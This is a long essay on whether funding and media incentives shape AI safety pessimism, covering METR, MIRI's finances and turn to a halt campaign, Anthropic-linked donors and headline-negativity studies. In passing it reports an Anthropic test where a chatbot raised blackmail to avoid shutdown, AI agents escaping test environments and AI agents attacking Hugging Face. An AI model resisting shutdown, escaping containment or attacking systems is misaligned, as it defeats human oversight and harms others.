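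A gift can also do harm, in which case the difference in brackets is negative. Critics of the $30 million grant to OpenAI say it sped up AI progress and so made the danger worse. Its defenders reply that OpenAI would have raised the money elsewhere slightly later, and that the grant may have bought some influence over safety. Both sides use the same formula and disagree only about what would have happened without the grant. Lightcone Infrastructure, a nonprofit that provides meeting places and websites for the field, shut down one of its main programmes because it could not tell whether the programme's effect had been good or bad.

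In these cases, the formula is little help in practice. Funders get so little feedback that they rely on indirect signs of progress and whatever theory of AI they already hold. A fundraiser who says her project will raise the odds by a tenth is very unlikely to be proved wrong. The bias most worth looking for in grant applications may therefore be applicants' excessive optimism about their own work.

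The field's history suggests that large donors preferred moderate views. By Campos and Schiff's account, influence moved around 2015 and 2016 from MIRI and its circle to people from effective altruism who thought the technical problems were less intractable and expected AI to improve more gradually. Karnofsky was one of them, and Open Philanthropy's funding went the same way. Campos and Schiff write that it is hard to overstate how far this let Open Philanthropy spread its views on strategy. This is a selection effect, but it favoured people who thought alignment could be solved over those who thought it nearly impossible.

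### What the accounts show

METR's accounts allow a rough test of what donors will pay to hear. METR grew out of Christiano's Alignment Research Center, and it measures whether AI models can do dangerous things, such as working for long periods without supervision. Its 2024 tax filing, reproduced in ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, lists revenue of $13,639,155, 99.7% of it from donations. METR spent $8.2 million, none of it on professional fundraisers. MIRI, which was telling the public that nobody could solve alignment in time, took in about a ninth of METR's revenue.

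Other groups that treat the problem as unsolved but worth working on have raised similar or larger sums:

- *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) announced commitments to a technical safety group during 2025. That is about twenty times MIRI's revenue for the year before.
- Epoch AI, which measures trends in AI, received $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Support us*. It is about fifteen times MIRI's 2024 revenue, in one grant from one donor.
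- METR itself raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, as METR announced that month.

The comparisons are unequal because commitments may cover several years while revenue covers one. Still, the differences are in the direction the donor's calculation predicts, and Wojick's rule predicts the opposite. If the worst news brought in the most money, MIRI should have been the richest group on the list.

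The comparison doesn't show why the donors made their choices. They may have preferred METR because its work was better, or because a measurement is useful whatever one believes about alignment. METR also needs more money because it has to compete with AI companies for engineers. Its founder, Barnes, writes in *Quick takes* that "skyrocketing" pay at those companies is one of the limits on its recruiting. A group that has savings or isn't asking for donations will report low revenue however popular its message is. US tax law also limits how much lobbying a charity may do, so foundations can fund research more easily than campaigns.

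2024 may also have been an unusual year. METR's year-end net assets exactly equalled its surplus for the year, which suggests that these were its first separate accounts, and a new charity may receive all its founding grants at once. A single gift like the $10 million that Moskovitz gave MIRI in another year would also have closed most of the gap.

Buterin's gift to the Future of Life Institute came about two years before the institute's letter asking for a pause, so he cannot have been rewarding the letter. The gift is weak evidence that donors reward such calls. It is better evidence that a large endowment lets an organisation say things its next donor might dislike.

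METR's success also doesn't prove that donors dislike alarm. Its grants grew in a year when AI agents broke out of their test environments, and Coefficient Giving called its own expansion urgent. METR doesn't need to say that alignment is failing, but it does need AI to seem dangerous enough to be worth measuring. An accuser could fairly say that the whole field shares this need, but a group can meet it by pointing to danger and uncertainty, without claiming that the research is off track.

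### Donors with shares in Anthropic

Some of the same donors also have a financial interest in AI development continuing. Moskovitz and Tallinn both invested early in Anthropic, whose founders left OpenAI promising to be more careful. According to Mint's *Who is Jaan Tallinn?*, Tallinn led its first large funding round, of $124 million, and could receive tens of billions of dollars, although nobody has disclosed the size of his stake. He also co-founded the Future of Life Institute. If governments had permanently halted advanced AI development, as some pessimists want, his shares would presumably have lost most of their value.

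Moskovitz attended Anthropic's board meetings as a non-voting observer. In early 2025 he and Tuna moved their shares into a nonprofit, which their spokesman would not name, so they would not profit personally. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) reproduces the New York Times report on this, published the day Anthropic's shares began trading. Forbes had put the holding at up to 0.8% of the company, which would be worth as much as $12 billion at the November 2026 valuation of $1.5 trillion.

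The transfer removes Moskovitz's most obvious motive, but he may care more about how much he can give away than about how much he owns, and the amount he can give still depends on Anthropic's share price. Yet he told the Times that "Anthropic and everyone else on the frontier should slow down and stop racing." If investors had taken this advice seriously, his charity would have lost money, so the shares don't explain why he said it.

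In September 2026, Kevin Bass, who writes a newsletter, claimed that all of this formed a circle in which alarming stories about AI raise the value of Anthropic, Moskovitz's shares pay for METR, and METR gives Anthropic suspiciously good safety reviews. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* reported the claim without checking it. Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Coefficient Giving, replied that the shares had not gone to his organization.

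Bass's account needs evidence that METR's reviews are too kind, which an ownership diagram can't provide. But the diagram does help show what to expect from the financial interests involved. Sacks says the donors are funding alarm, and Bass says they are also funding reassurance. Both could be true if the message were that AI is extremely dangerous and Anthropic is handling it well. A donor with Anthropic shares would have reason to like that message and to dislike the claim that nobody, including Anthropic, can solve alignment in time.

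METR has changed its donation rules because of this problem. Barnes once wrote that it was open to donations from employees of AI companies if they weren't senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. METR now refuses gifts from anyone who works at a leading AI company, and says it has never accepted money from the companies themselves. It does use large amounts of free computing from them, through access to their models. Its other funders include the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and Britain's AI Security Institute, so it doesn't rely on Moskovitz alone.

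Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and has criticised its safety practices, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he saw a real risk that many advocates were "too cozy with AI companies and too reticent to propose solutions" that would significantly hurt the companies. He thinks this danger extends well beyond METR, though he said advocates were not raising the alarm to help AI companies.

Kokotajlo gave no example in the article, and donations are only one possible cause. Safety groups also need the AI companies' cooperation. Anthropic agreed in September to give METR access to its employees and internal records for eight weeks. After AI agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI turned to Redwood Research, which Coefficient Giving helped to start and still funds (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). A group that depends on such invitations has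 a reason to avoid calling for the company to close, even if it takes none of the company's money. If Kokotajlo is right, the public hears less pessimism from these groups than their staff feel, which is the reverse of the usual accusation.

### The money that is about to arrive

Anthropic's staff may soon matter more than all existing donors. The company sold shares to the public at $83 each on 18 November 2026, and *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes what it and its people have promised to give away.

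About half of Anthropic's staff have joined a scheme in which the company matches the shares they give to charity, adding one share for each share from newer employees and three for each share from longer-serving ones. TechCrunch estimated that, at $95 a share, employees had pledged about $23 billion in stock and the company would add roughly $53 billion. The seven founders have also promised 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price. In its filing, Anthropic calls those promises "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent.

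Very little of this has reached any charity. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027, and the founders may have to wait until that November. Some of the stock will go into donor-advised funds, accounts that let a donor recommend grants later, with no deadline for paying out. The share price is also unstable, and had fallen to $87.64 within three trading days.

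How much will go to AI safety is uncertain. UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* reports that TechCrunch's interviews suggested the employees' money would probably go to groups linked to effective altruism and AI safety research. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, an Associated Press report, describes global health and animal charities also preparing for donations. Even 1% of the employees' pledges and the matching shares would be about $760 million, more than twice what Open Philanthropy gave to AI safety by 2023.

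These donors know more about alignment than most philanthropists, and some are clearly worried about it. They also work for a company trying to build very advanced AI, and most presumably believe that someone can do it safely. A nonprofit asking them for money will find it easier to call for more alignment research than to say their employer should stop. Groups with the more acceptable message will then be able to hire more people, which would be another selection effect.

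In October, Anthropic put 5% of its shares into its own, separate charitable fund. The shares were worth about $74 billion at the price on 23 November. Anthropic has paid for politics in other ways, but according to its *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), none of this stock will pay for lobbying or political giving.

### Public First Action

The main recipient is Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards and supports candidates from both parties. Anthropic gave it $20 million early in 2026 and had given $40 million by November. In July, Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had also given $1 million of his own money to a super PAC that favours AI safeguards.

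Public First Action is a nonprofit that does not have to name its donors. It can give money to super PACs, which do have to name theirs but need only list Public First Action. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* calculated that Public First Action had sent at least $5.5 million to its super PACs. Anthropic had given its first $20 million on the condition that it not be used to influence federal elections, so the $5.5 million must have come from other donors, whom Public First Action declined to name.

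A few donors gave directly to the super PACs, so their names appear in public records. They include Jan Leike, who now leads alignment work at Anthropic, and Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at Berkeley, who gave $500,000. Cohen told Transformer that the arrangement "seems pretty standard", and in American politics it generally is. The secrecy is still embarrassing for Public First Action, which lists accountability and transparency as its top AI policy issue. Its main opponent, Leading the Future, a super PAC backed by Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, names all its donors, although it also funds a group that doesn't.

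People can discount a campaign's claims for its donors' interests only if they know who the donors are. Nobody outside the group can tell whether its hidden donors are people who fear AI, whose money would be much like Moskovitz's, or people who hold Anthropic shares. Shareholders might also gain from rules that burden Anthropic's rivals, which would make them bootleggers in Yandle's original sense.

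Either way, they are paying for a message about safeguards, and a voter could agree with it while believing that alignment research is going well. The group's plans remain moderate. After the midterms it set out its aims for 2027 in a memo, reported by the Russian technology site iXBT in *Anthropic готовит политическую кампанию против Big Tech перед выборами в США* (2026) ("Anthropic prepares a political campaign against Big Tech before the US elections"). The group wants federal AI laws that leave states free to make their own, and wants AI to be a main issue in the 2028 elections. iXBT's account of the memo mentions no campaign for a halt.

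## MIRI's move from research to campaigning for a halt

MIRI now campaigns for a halt, but it used to ask donors to fund alignment research. Its strategy papers and tax filings cover both periods. If MIRI became more pessimistic because pessimism brought in money, the timing of changes in its views and its income should be consistent with that.

### From alignment research to "Shut it Down"

MIRI's founders originally wanted to speed up AI because they assumed that a more intelligent mind would also be more moral. Yudkowsky later decided that this was completely wrong, and the institute turned to alignment around 2003, according to its January strategy update (MIRI 2024). Campos and Schiff date the change two years later. From 2013 its main subject was agent foundations, the mathematical study of how an idealised reasoner would form beliefs and pursue goals. In 2017 it moved most of its effort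 to new alignment projects that needed more engineering.

In December 2020, Soares, then MIRI's executive director, wrote that the research push had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He said MIRI was regrouping and looking for plans that might still have a chance, but he did not propose a campaign. A year later, MIRI still had no plan, and Yudkowsky called the situation "incredibly grim" and said he saw no way out through hard work alone.

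In 2022 Yudkowsky wrote two essays that became the best-known statements of this view. "Death with Dignity" appeared on April Fools' Day on LessWrong, an online forum where much of this debate takes place, and its title presented it as MIRI's new strategy. It assumed that humanity would not solve alignment and suggested that people work for a more dignified death instead. Yudkowsky measured dignity by the logarithm of humanity's odds of survival, so doubling odds of one in a million would add as much dignity as doubling odds of one in ten. Because of the date, readers could treat the essay as a joke, but he had been saying much the same thing for months.

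"AGI Ruin", published that June, gave more than forty numbered points on why the first sufficiently powerful AI would probably kill everyone. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly whatever people can.) Yudkowsky thought that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, people could probably build a safe superintelligence within six months, so the paper did not claim that alignment was impossible. But no such textbook exists, and he expected that humanity would have to get alignment right the first time it mattered.

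MIRI changed its mind about politics the next year. OpenAI released GPT-4, and in March 2023 Yudkowsky argued in Time magazine for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large AI training runs. His article was the most visited page on Time's website for a week. Later that year MIRI's new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, attended a US Senate forum, where Majority Leader Chuck Schumer opened by asking everyone for their probability of doomsday. MIRI would not have predicted this much interest a few months earlier.

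In a January 2024 strategy update, Bourgon wrote that MIRI thought it "very unlikely" that alignment research would progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction, so policy and communications would probably take priority over research. He said MIRI had lost hope in a technical solution and gained hope of persuading people. Policy work still seemed very unlikely to succeed, but every other plan MIRI knew of seemed worse.

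Lisa Thiergart, a MIRI staff member, disagreed in a footnote to the update. She wrote that research was still what MIRI did best, and that careful technical arguments aimed at government scientists and AI companies would achieve more over the next few years than philosophical arguments aimed at the public.

In May, MIRI (2024) published a communications strategy with the heading "Shut it Down". MIRI aimed to convince the major powers to end frontier AI development everywhere, and said that nothing less would prevent disaster. People had advised MIRI's communications manager to be more diplomatic. She wrote that she refused because many groups already took the pragmatic approach, and many of their staff agreed with MIRI in private but said something weaker in public. She offered no evidence for this, though Kokotajlo has said something similar about advocates in general.

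MIRI's alignment researchers went different ways after it started to scale back their work in late 2020. Evan Hubinger, who was among its best-paid staff until 2022, is now a researcher at Anthropic, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Safety Leader Halts Retirement Savings, Fearing Technology Could Wipe Out Humanity* (2026). MIRI wants governments to stop Anthropic's main business. Benya Fallenstein, a research fellow since at least 2023, was still on MIRI's payroll in 2024.

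By then, MIRI's research was mostly about AI governance rather than alignment. Its 2024 tax filing, *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax*, describes the research team's work as technical analysis in support of governance. It names three publications, which cover what AI evaluations can prove, how regulators should use them, and how countries could verify an international agreement. At the end of 2025, MIRI still supported a small amount of its own alignment research.

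### The accounts

ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* collects the figures from MIRI's tax filings. The table shows them in millions of dollars, alongside what MIRI was doing at the time.

| Year | Revenue | Donations | Spending | Savings at year end | What MIRI was doing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 4.8 | 4.5 | 6.1 | 8.6 | Alignment research |
| 2020 | 7.8 | 7.6 | 7.7 | 9.6 | Says in December that its main research has failed |
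| 2021 | 25.6 | 25.8 | 6.8 | 29.6 | Looks for a new plan |
| 2022 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 5.3 | 23.8 | "Death with Dignity" and "AGI Ruin" |
| 2023 | 1.9 | 1.2 | 6.9 | 19.7 | Turns to policy and communications |
| 2024 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 6.5 | 15.2 | Campaigns to "Shut it Down" |

(Donations exceed revenue in 2021 because MIRI lost money on assets it sold.)

Donations to MIRI fell to $1,200,992 in 2023 and $595,907 in 2024, when MIRI earned slightly more from investments than it received in donations. METR received about 23 times as much in donations as MIRI that year.

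MIRI did little fundraising, however, and spent only $22,430 on it in 2024. It ran no formal fundraiser between 2019 and December 2025 because gifts in 2020 and 2021 had left it with plenty of money. It had planned to hold one in 2024, but late that year MIRI (2024) told supporters that it had enough for just over two years and did not urgently need more.

A year later, MIRI did ask for donations, with a target of $6 million. It expected to end 2025 with $10 million in savings after spending about $7.1 million that year, and it wanted enough to cover two years of its planned $8 million annual budget (MIRI, 2025). The Survival and Flourishing Fund promised to match the first $1.6 million.

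Donors gave $1.8 million, most of it in the last week of December, and matching funds brought the total to $3.4 million. That was 57% of the target but still the most successful fundraiser MIRI had run. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports two much larger gifts early in 2026. An anonymous donor gave $2.9 million to complete the original target, and Moskovitz gave $10 million, about three times what MIRI had received from all donors in the previous three years for which there are filings.

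Moskovitz had supported MIRI for some time. His and Tuna's Open Philanthropy has given MIRI $15.9 million in all, more than any other donor listed in MIRI's *Top Contributors*. Buterin is second at $5.4 million.

MIRI said the new money left it in a very strong position for the next few years. As of December 4, 2026, it does not appear to have announced another fundraiser for that month.

### Whether the dates fit the charge

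If MIRI had become pessimistic to attract donations, it should have made its darker statements when it expected them to raise money, and the money should have followed fairly soon. The first such statement came at a bad time to put donations at risk. In December 2020 MIRI had $9.6 million in savings and was spending $7.7 million a year, so its savings would last about fifteen months. Donors gave mainly to fund alignment research, and Soares told them that most of this research had failed. This was a statement against interest, a claim that harms whoever makes it. By the donor's calculation, a research institute raises the most money by calling its problem open.

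The best evidence for the charge is that donations more than tripled in 2021, to nearly $26 million, after MIRI admitted that its own projects had failed. But such an admission is a strange way to frighten people into giving, and the price of cryptocurrency is a likelier explanation. MIRI says it has historically received a lot from donors with cryptocurrency in boom years, and 2021 was one. Some donors may also have admired Soares's honesty, which the accounts don't rule out.

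Donations to MIRI fell by 94% in 2022, the year Yudkowsky published "Death with Dignity" and "AGI Ruin". If pessimism had attracted the earlier donations, they should have risen even higher that year. They fell again in 2023, when MIRI turned to campaigning, and halved in 2024, when it told governments to shut the industry down. The large gifts of 2026 came more than five years after Soares's admission, and someone who had invented an opinion for money would probably have given up before then.

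The fall in donations doesn't show that donors disliked the message, since MIRI wasn't running fundraisers. According to its accounts, MIRI spent $18.7 million from 2022 to 2024 and received $3.4 million in donations, so most of the money for the change of direction came from people who had given by 2021, before there was a campaign to support. MIRI could therefore put off fundraising and, like the Future of Life Institute after Buterin's gift, say what it liked for a while without depending on new donations.

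MIRI also doesn't seem to have known that the campaign would bring in money. Late in 2024 it wrote that the new strategy might be easier to fund than alignment research, since the argument was simpler and more people had heard of the danger. It said the strategy might also be harder to fund, in which case MIRI would have to cut back drastically. It asked supporters to donate or get in touch partly to find out. This is MIRI's own account of its thinking, but the low fundraising costs are consistent with it.

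The order of events makes it unlikely that donations caused MIRI's pessimism, but it doesn't show what sustains that pessimism now. Money that arrived in 2026 can make an opinion from 2020 harder to give up in 2027. MIRI's budget, hiring and largest recent gifts now support a campaign that makes sense only if alignment research is likely to fail. Before 2023, a breakthrough in alignment would have been the best news MIRI could have given its donors, but today MIRI would have to explain to them why they were paying for the campaign.

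### Yudkowsky's pay

Yudkowsky's pay is the strongest evidence in MIRI's accounts for the charge that AI safety critics gain from saying alignment is off track. It tripled from $188,233 in 2022 to $573,477 in 2023, the year MIRI turned to campaigning. In 2024 MIRI paid him $599,970, not counting about $12,000 in other benefits. That happened to be $4,063 more than all the donations MIRI received that year.

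The filing describes in general terms how MIRI sets its leaders' pay. Someone compiles reports that include salaries elsewhere in the industry, the board discusses them and votes, and anyone with a conflict of interest stays out of both. Yudkowsky chairs the board, so under this rule his colleagues would have decided his salary without him. This procedure is normal for an American charity, but it does not explain why the board set his pay at about two and a half times that of the chief executive ($241,531) or Soares ($236,614).

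MIRI has also paid this much for work other than campaigning. In 2021 it paid another employee, Edward Kmett, $599,902, almost exactly what Yudkowsky earned three years later. Kmett had received about $400,000 in each of the two previous years, when alignment research was still MIRI's main work. Yudkowsky's defenders compare his salary with those at AI companies, where they say a safety researcher can start at between $310,000 and $460,000 plus shares. His critics reply that his experience is so unusual that he would struggle to find another job like this one, and that the money would stop if he announced that AI was safe.

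Yudkowsky has answered the second point. He says a donor once gave him cryptocurrency, separately from MIRI, partly so that he would have the savings to speak freely or change his mind. He also says he has already changed MIRI's public mission twice without losing his job. The first time, he had to tell MIRI's main financial supporter, who was funding it to speed up AI, that alignment might be a problem.

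This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks he always says what his donors want to hear. It is a weaker reply to the charge that he gains from saying alignment is off track, because both times he became more worried about AI. Nobody knows how MIRI's supporters would react if he became less worried. The private gift makes it easier for him to find out, but not for his colleagues.

A salary of this size is a conflict of interest by Bero and Grundy's standard, since he could give it up and it pushes his views in a predictable direction. But it came after the opinions it is supposed to explain. He was earning $166,490 when he called the situation "incredibly grim". Two of the research staff on the same tax filing earned more than that, and Kmett earned far more.

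### What a campaign for a halt assumes

MIRI was pessimistic for more than two years after Soares's admission without campaigning, so pessimism alone does not explain the change. MIRI also needed to believe that governments might listen.

To campaign for a halt, MIRI has to believe that alignment will probably not be ready in time, that enough governments could agree on a halt and enforce it, and that the extra time would be useful. It doesn't have to assume that alignment is impossible, and its campaign would make less sense if it did. If nobody could ever align smarter-than-human AI, a halt would help only for as long as it lasted. MIRI also wants humanity to build such AI eventually and says that never doing so would be a tragedy.

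The value of such a campaign can be written as a formula:

gain from the campaign = increase in the chance of a halt × (chance of avoiding catastrophe with a halt − chance without one)

Suppose a campaign makes a halt one percentage point more likely. Suppose also that humanity has a 60% chance of avoiding catastrophe with a halt and a 5% chance without one. The campaign then improves humanity's chances by 0.55 of a percentage point. (These numbers are only an illustration, and MIRI would probably choose different ones.)

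If alignment research went even worse and the chance without a halt fell to 1%, the gain would rise about 7%, to 0.59 of a point. If research went so well that the chance without a halt rose to 40%, the gain would fall 64%, to 0.20 of a point. In practice, good research would make a halt more useful too, because there would be more to build on during the pause. If it also raised the chance with a halt to 75%, the gain would be 0.35 of a point, 36% less than the original gain.

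This suggests that MIRI has little reason to exaggerate how badly alignment research is going. Its supporters already think the research is failing, so making them gloomier would add very little to the case for a halt. It has much more to lose by admitting that the research is going well. If its interests do bias it, it is more likely to be slow to credit good results than to invent bad ones.

The case for a halt also depends on how soon AGI will arrive. In the autumn of 2023, MIRI asked most of its researchers how many years away they thought AGI was. The median answer was nine years and the average was 14.6, but one person said 52, a timeline that would make a halt much less urgent.

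Donors are unlikely to fund a campaign they think can't win, so a group that wants a halt has a reason to be optimistic about governments as well as pessimistic about alignment. In its 2025 fundraising appeal, MIRI said that extinction was the default outcome but that humanity could still "hit the brakes". It also reported more productive talks with policymakers and said several members of Congress had told it that Yudkowsky and Soares's book had affected their thinking. In October 2026, MIRI updated a memo collecting statements by Chinese officials and public figures that show an interest in global AI governance, which is evidence that a halt is at least possible. These hopeful claims warrant the same caution as the gloomy ones, because MIRI's campaign depends on both.

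To its credit, MIRI has not always sounded hopeful. In January 2024 it told donors that its own policy plan was very unlikely to work, which was a poor way to raise money. More recently, Soares put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 50%, but said it was not inevitable. Both claims help a campaign for a halt, which is necessary if extinction is likely and worth supporting if it can still be avoided.

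The purpose of a halt is less clear. MIRI's official aim is a halt until people understand AI far better than they do now. But Soares and Yudkowsky don't think humans at their present level of intelligence should attempt alignment at all. They would prefer researchers to work first on making people smarter, perhaps by copying human minds into computers, and to leave alignment to those smarter people. Others at MIRI are more hopeful about ordinary researchers. If Soares and Yudkowsky are right, then for a halt to be useful, governments would have to agree to it and keep enforcing it until the technology for making people smarter, which is also very difficult to develop, was ready.

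Short of a halt, MIRI asks governments and AI companies to prepare an "off switch", meaning the laws, technical controls and procedures they would need to stop dangerous AI development quickly if they chose to. Someone who thinks alignment is going fairly well could support this as a precaution. If good news about alignment arrived, MIRI could fall back on this request without having to admit that its whole campaign had been a mistake.

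### How costly good news would be

The larger request is harder to adjust. According to MIRI's communications strategy, politicians will pass strong enough laws only if they understand that misaligned superhuman AI will kill everyone, including their children. Otherwise, ordinary political bargaining would weaken such laws until they were useless. If a respected laboratory announced real progress on alignment, politicians would have a reason to settle for weaker laws. On MIRI's theory, good news about alignment could therefore be dangerous even if it was true, unless the progress was large enough to remove the danger from AI itself.

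MIRI's staff have reasons of their own not to welcome promising alignment results. An alignment researcher whom MIRI employed in 2019 might have made her name with such a result, but a writer it hired in 2025 to warn the public would need a new job. At the end of 2025 the communications team had about seven full-time members, counting Soares and Yudkowsky, and MIRI planned to hire more. According to its strategy, it looked for candidates who wrote very well, kept to valid arguments and were "aligned with MIRI's perspective". Few campaigns hire people who disagree with them, but this selection means that fewer people at MIRI are likely to say that a new result looks promising.

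Donors add to the pressure, although less than one might expect. About 350 people gave to the December 2025 fundraiser, including 195 new donors who presumably came for the campaign for a halt. The other 155 had given before and provided 62% of the money, averaging roughly $7,200 each compared with $3,500 for new donors. Many of these returning donors may have supported the alignment research that MIRI has mostly abandoned, and people who stayed through one change of direction might stay through another.

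In its January 2024 update, MIRI tells staff to drop any belief or strategy that turns out to be wrong, and recommends that they "keep your identity small", so that no particular belief becomes part of what MIRI is. It has changed its mind before, most obviously in 2020. But MIRI is much vaguer about what it would accept as proof that alignment was on track. It wants a halt to last until humanity's knowledge and justified confidence have "drastically changed", and neither strategy paper names an experiment or result that would count. MIRI concedes that regulators might find it hard to tell when they had reached the threshold, and its donors would have the same difficulty.

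This would matter less if MIRI took ordinary alignment research as a guide. But it thinks most of the field works on questions that have little to do with the core difficulties, or assumes those difficulties away. If that is correct, MIRI is right to ignore most announcements of progress, but a biased organisation would ignore them too. MIRI's dismissal of a result is informative only if MIRI would have welcomed a better one, and listeners can't tell whether it would have without a standard set in advance. On this subject MIRI is closer to Ben than to Anna, even if everyone there is sincere.

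One reader of the update raised a similar worry. They feared that if MIRI staked everything on the claim that alignment is hard, and then progress came along that was real, or that most people couldn't tell was an illusion, MIRI would lose so much credibility that nobody would listen to its other warnings. Another reader replied that MIRI should say what it believes, and that people ought to trust it less if it proved wrong. Someone at MIRI agreed, and added that they would be much less keen on government intervention without the premise that alignment won't be solved in time.

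That last remark is the closest MIRI comes in this exchange to saying what would change its course. It supports the charge in one respect, because by this account the campaign does depend on alignment being off track. But the person also openly stated which belief the campaign depends on, and accepted that MIRI should lose credibility if that belief is false. Someone who wanted to protect the campaign in case the belief turned out to be false would have kept the premise vaguer.

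A different commenter questioned the premise that alignment will take too long to solve. By this commenter's estimate, only ten to twenty people had ever tried original approaches, and many of them shared the same basic assumptions. Physicists in the late nineteenth century spent decades looking for the ether, a substance supposed to carry light, because nearly all of them believed in absolute rest. Progress came quickly once Einstein dropped that assumption. The failure of a few like-minded people is therefore weak evidence that a problem will take too long. This is a good objection, but it shows only that a breakthrough could come soon, and MIRI claims that one probably won't.

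Outsiders can't easily judge how much weight to give MIRI's own failure. For years MIRI kept its research private by default because it feared that publishing would help people build dangerous AI sooner. Some potential donors have complained about this. One asked for a list of MIRI's projects and their budgets over several years, with at least a rough description and the hours spent for anything too dangerous to publish. An employee, giving a personal view, replied that MIRI publishes no such list mainly because it prefers donors who will fund a range of long shots without a justification for each one, and less because of secrecy. The employee also said that the research push that ended around 2020 and 2021 was the right bet but had produced essentially nothing.

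Other, angrier critics accuse Yudkowsky of having realised as early as 2015 that he had no workable plan for alignment, and of not saying so until "Death with Dignity" in 2022. They base this on an interview he gave, but others dispute their reading of it, and Soares's public admission in 2020 doesn't fit well with their account. If the accusation were true, MIRI would have been hiding its pessimism while it raised money for research, which is the reverse of the usual charge. The donor's calculation would lead one to expect this from a research institute.

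The secrecy also weakens MIRI's case. MIRI thinks alignment is off track partly because its own serious efforts failed, but outsiders have to take most of that on trust. They cannot tell whether good ideas failed for a deep reason or the ideas were poor to begin with. MIRI may have had good grounds for keeping the work private, but its failure should count for less than one that other researchers can examine and try to repair.

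MIRI's newest public appeal does not address whether alignment is on track. In November 2026, MIRI launched an advertising campaign with an agency called Don't Panic, including a video for cinemas and plans for outdoor advertising in New York. Bourgon said the public had never agreed to the risks that AI companies were taking. rcc (2026), in *rcc's Shortform*, welcomed the effort but complained that the video didn't define superintelligence or explain why it threatens everything people love. Viewers had to visit a website for the reasoning. Another reader thought the advertisement was fine because plenty of people already distrust AI companies. If MIRI left out the argument because it expected distrust to be enough, it was relying more on the public's mood than on anything it has learned about alignment.

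## Media attention and the reward for alarm

MIRI is paying for its advertisements, but pessimists also get free attention when journalists and video makers expect a warning to draw an audience. That attention rewards a pessimist only if someone turns her claim into a headline, the headline draws more people than a calmer one would have, and some of those people then give her something she wants, such as donations or influence over a law. Any of these steps can fail. For example, people may click and forget, or the money may go to the publisher instead of her.

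### What a negative word is worth

The effect of gloomy headlines on clicks is the easiest part to measure, because the website Upworthy ran thousands of headline experiments between 2013 and 2015. Its editors wrote several headlines for the same story, showed each visitor one at random and counted the clicks, so differences in clicks could be attributed to the wording. In *Negativity drives online news consumption*, Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023) analysed 12,448 of these experiments, covering 53,699 headlines and more than 205 million headline views.

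In a headline of average length (about 15 words), each negative word, such as "wrong" or "awful", raised the click rate by 2.3%, and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. These changes are relative to an average click rate of only 1.39%. If 100,000 people saw a typical headline, about 1,390 would click, and an extra negative word would bring in 32 more.

Words associated with fear, the emotion that pessimists supposedly sell, reduced clicks somewhat. Robertson and colleagues had predicted that both fear and anger words would increase clicks, but anger words made no clear difference. Sad words did increase them. An accuser could point out that negative words had their strongest effect in stories about government and the economy, which include much of the news about AI regulation. But Upworthy's headlines also drew fewer clicks as the years passed, possibly because readers had become used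 to its style, so a reward for alarm may fade over time.

Gligorić, Lifchits and colleagues (2023) used the same archive in *Linguistic effects on news headline success* to test how well wording predicts which of two headlines will win. Negative words were again associated with an advantage, though words like "I" and "my" were associated with a slightly bigger one. Using all the features of wording together, they picked the winner 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Someone who exaggerates in a headline therefore risks her reputation for a very small expected gain in clicks.

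The reward seems to be much larger for sharing than for clicking. Watson, van der Linden and colleagues (2024), in *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media*, followed 95,282 articles from four British and American newspapers and found that Facebook and Twitter users posted links to the negative ones 1.91 times as often. The study was observational, so part of the difference may come from the events the articles reported. Still, a journalist who notices which of her articles spread has a reason to write more negative ones. Fear may also matter more for sharing. Robertson and colleagues suggest that earlier research on sharing may have found stronger effects of fear and anger than they did because people share in front of their friends but click in private.

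### Video makers and the groups that pay them

Drew Spartz's experience suggests a far bigger reward than Upworthy's experiments do. Spartz runs Species, a YouTube channel about AI safety with more than 300,000 subscribers. He made a video about a test at Anthropic in which a chatbot raised the possibility of blackmailing someone to avoid being switched off, and it flopped. He then replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", because of a detail he found deep in Anthropic's paper, and the video reached 10 million views, according to his account in The Philadelphia Inquirer.

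This is his own account of one video, with nothing to compare it to. "Blackmail" is already a negative word, so the Upworthy results give little reason to expect that replacing it with another negative word would make much difference. A small advantage can grow, though, if YouTube recommends a video because people are clicking on it. Spartz has since moved from industry news to stories, some of them about how superhuman AI might take over the world. He says such stories evoke "the most primal caveman emotion".

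Attention clearly influenced what he made. It rewarded the more frightening of two details from the same experiment, but neither was about the pace of alignment research. A video titled "Alignment research is behind schedule" would probably have done worse than the one about blackmail. The attention incentive therefore mostly encourages people to say that AI is dangerous, and only indirectly to say that alignment is off track.

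ControlAI's figures show that an alarming message may get little attention by itself. All the videos on its own YouTube channel together had just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026. A single video that it paid another creator to make had 1.6 million, and an episode of the science show SciShow that it sponsored had 1.8 million, each roughly 200 times the total for its own channel. In both cases, the nonprofit paid the creator for access to an audience the creator had built with other subjects.

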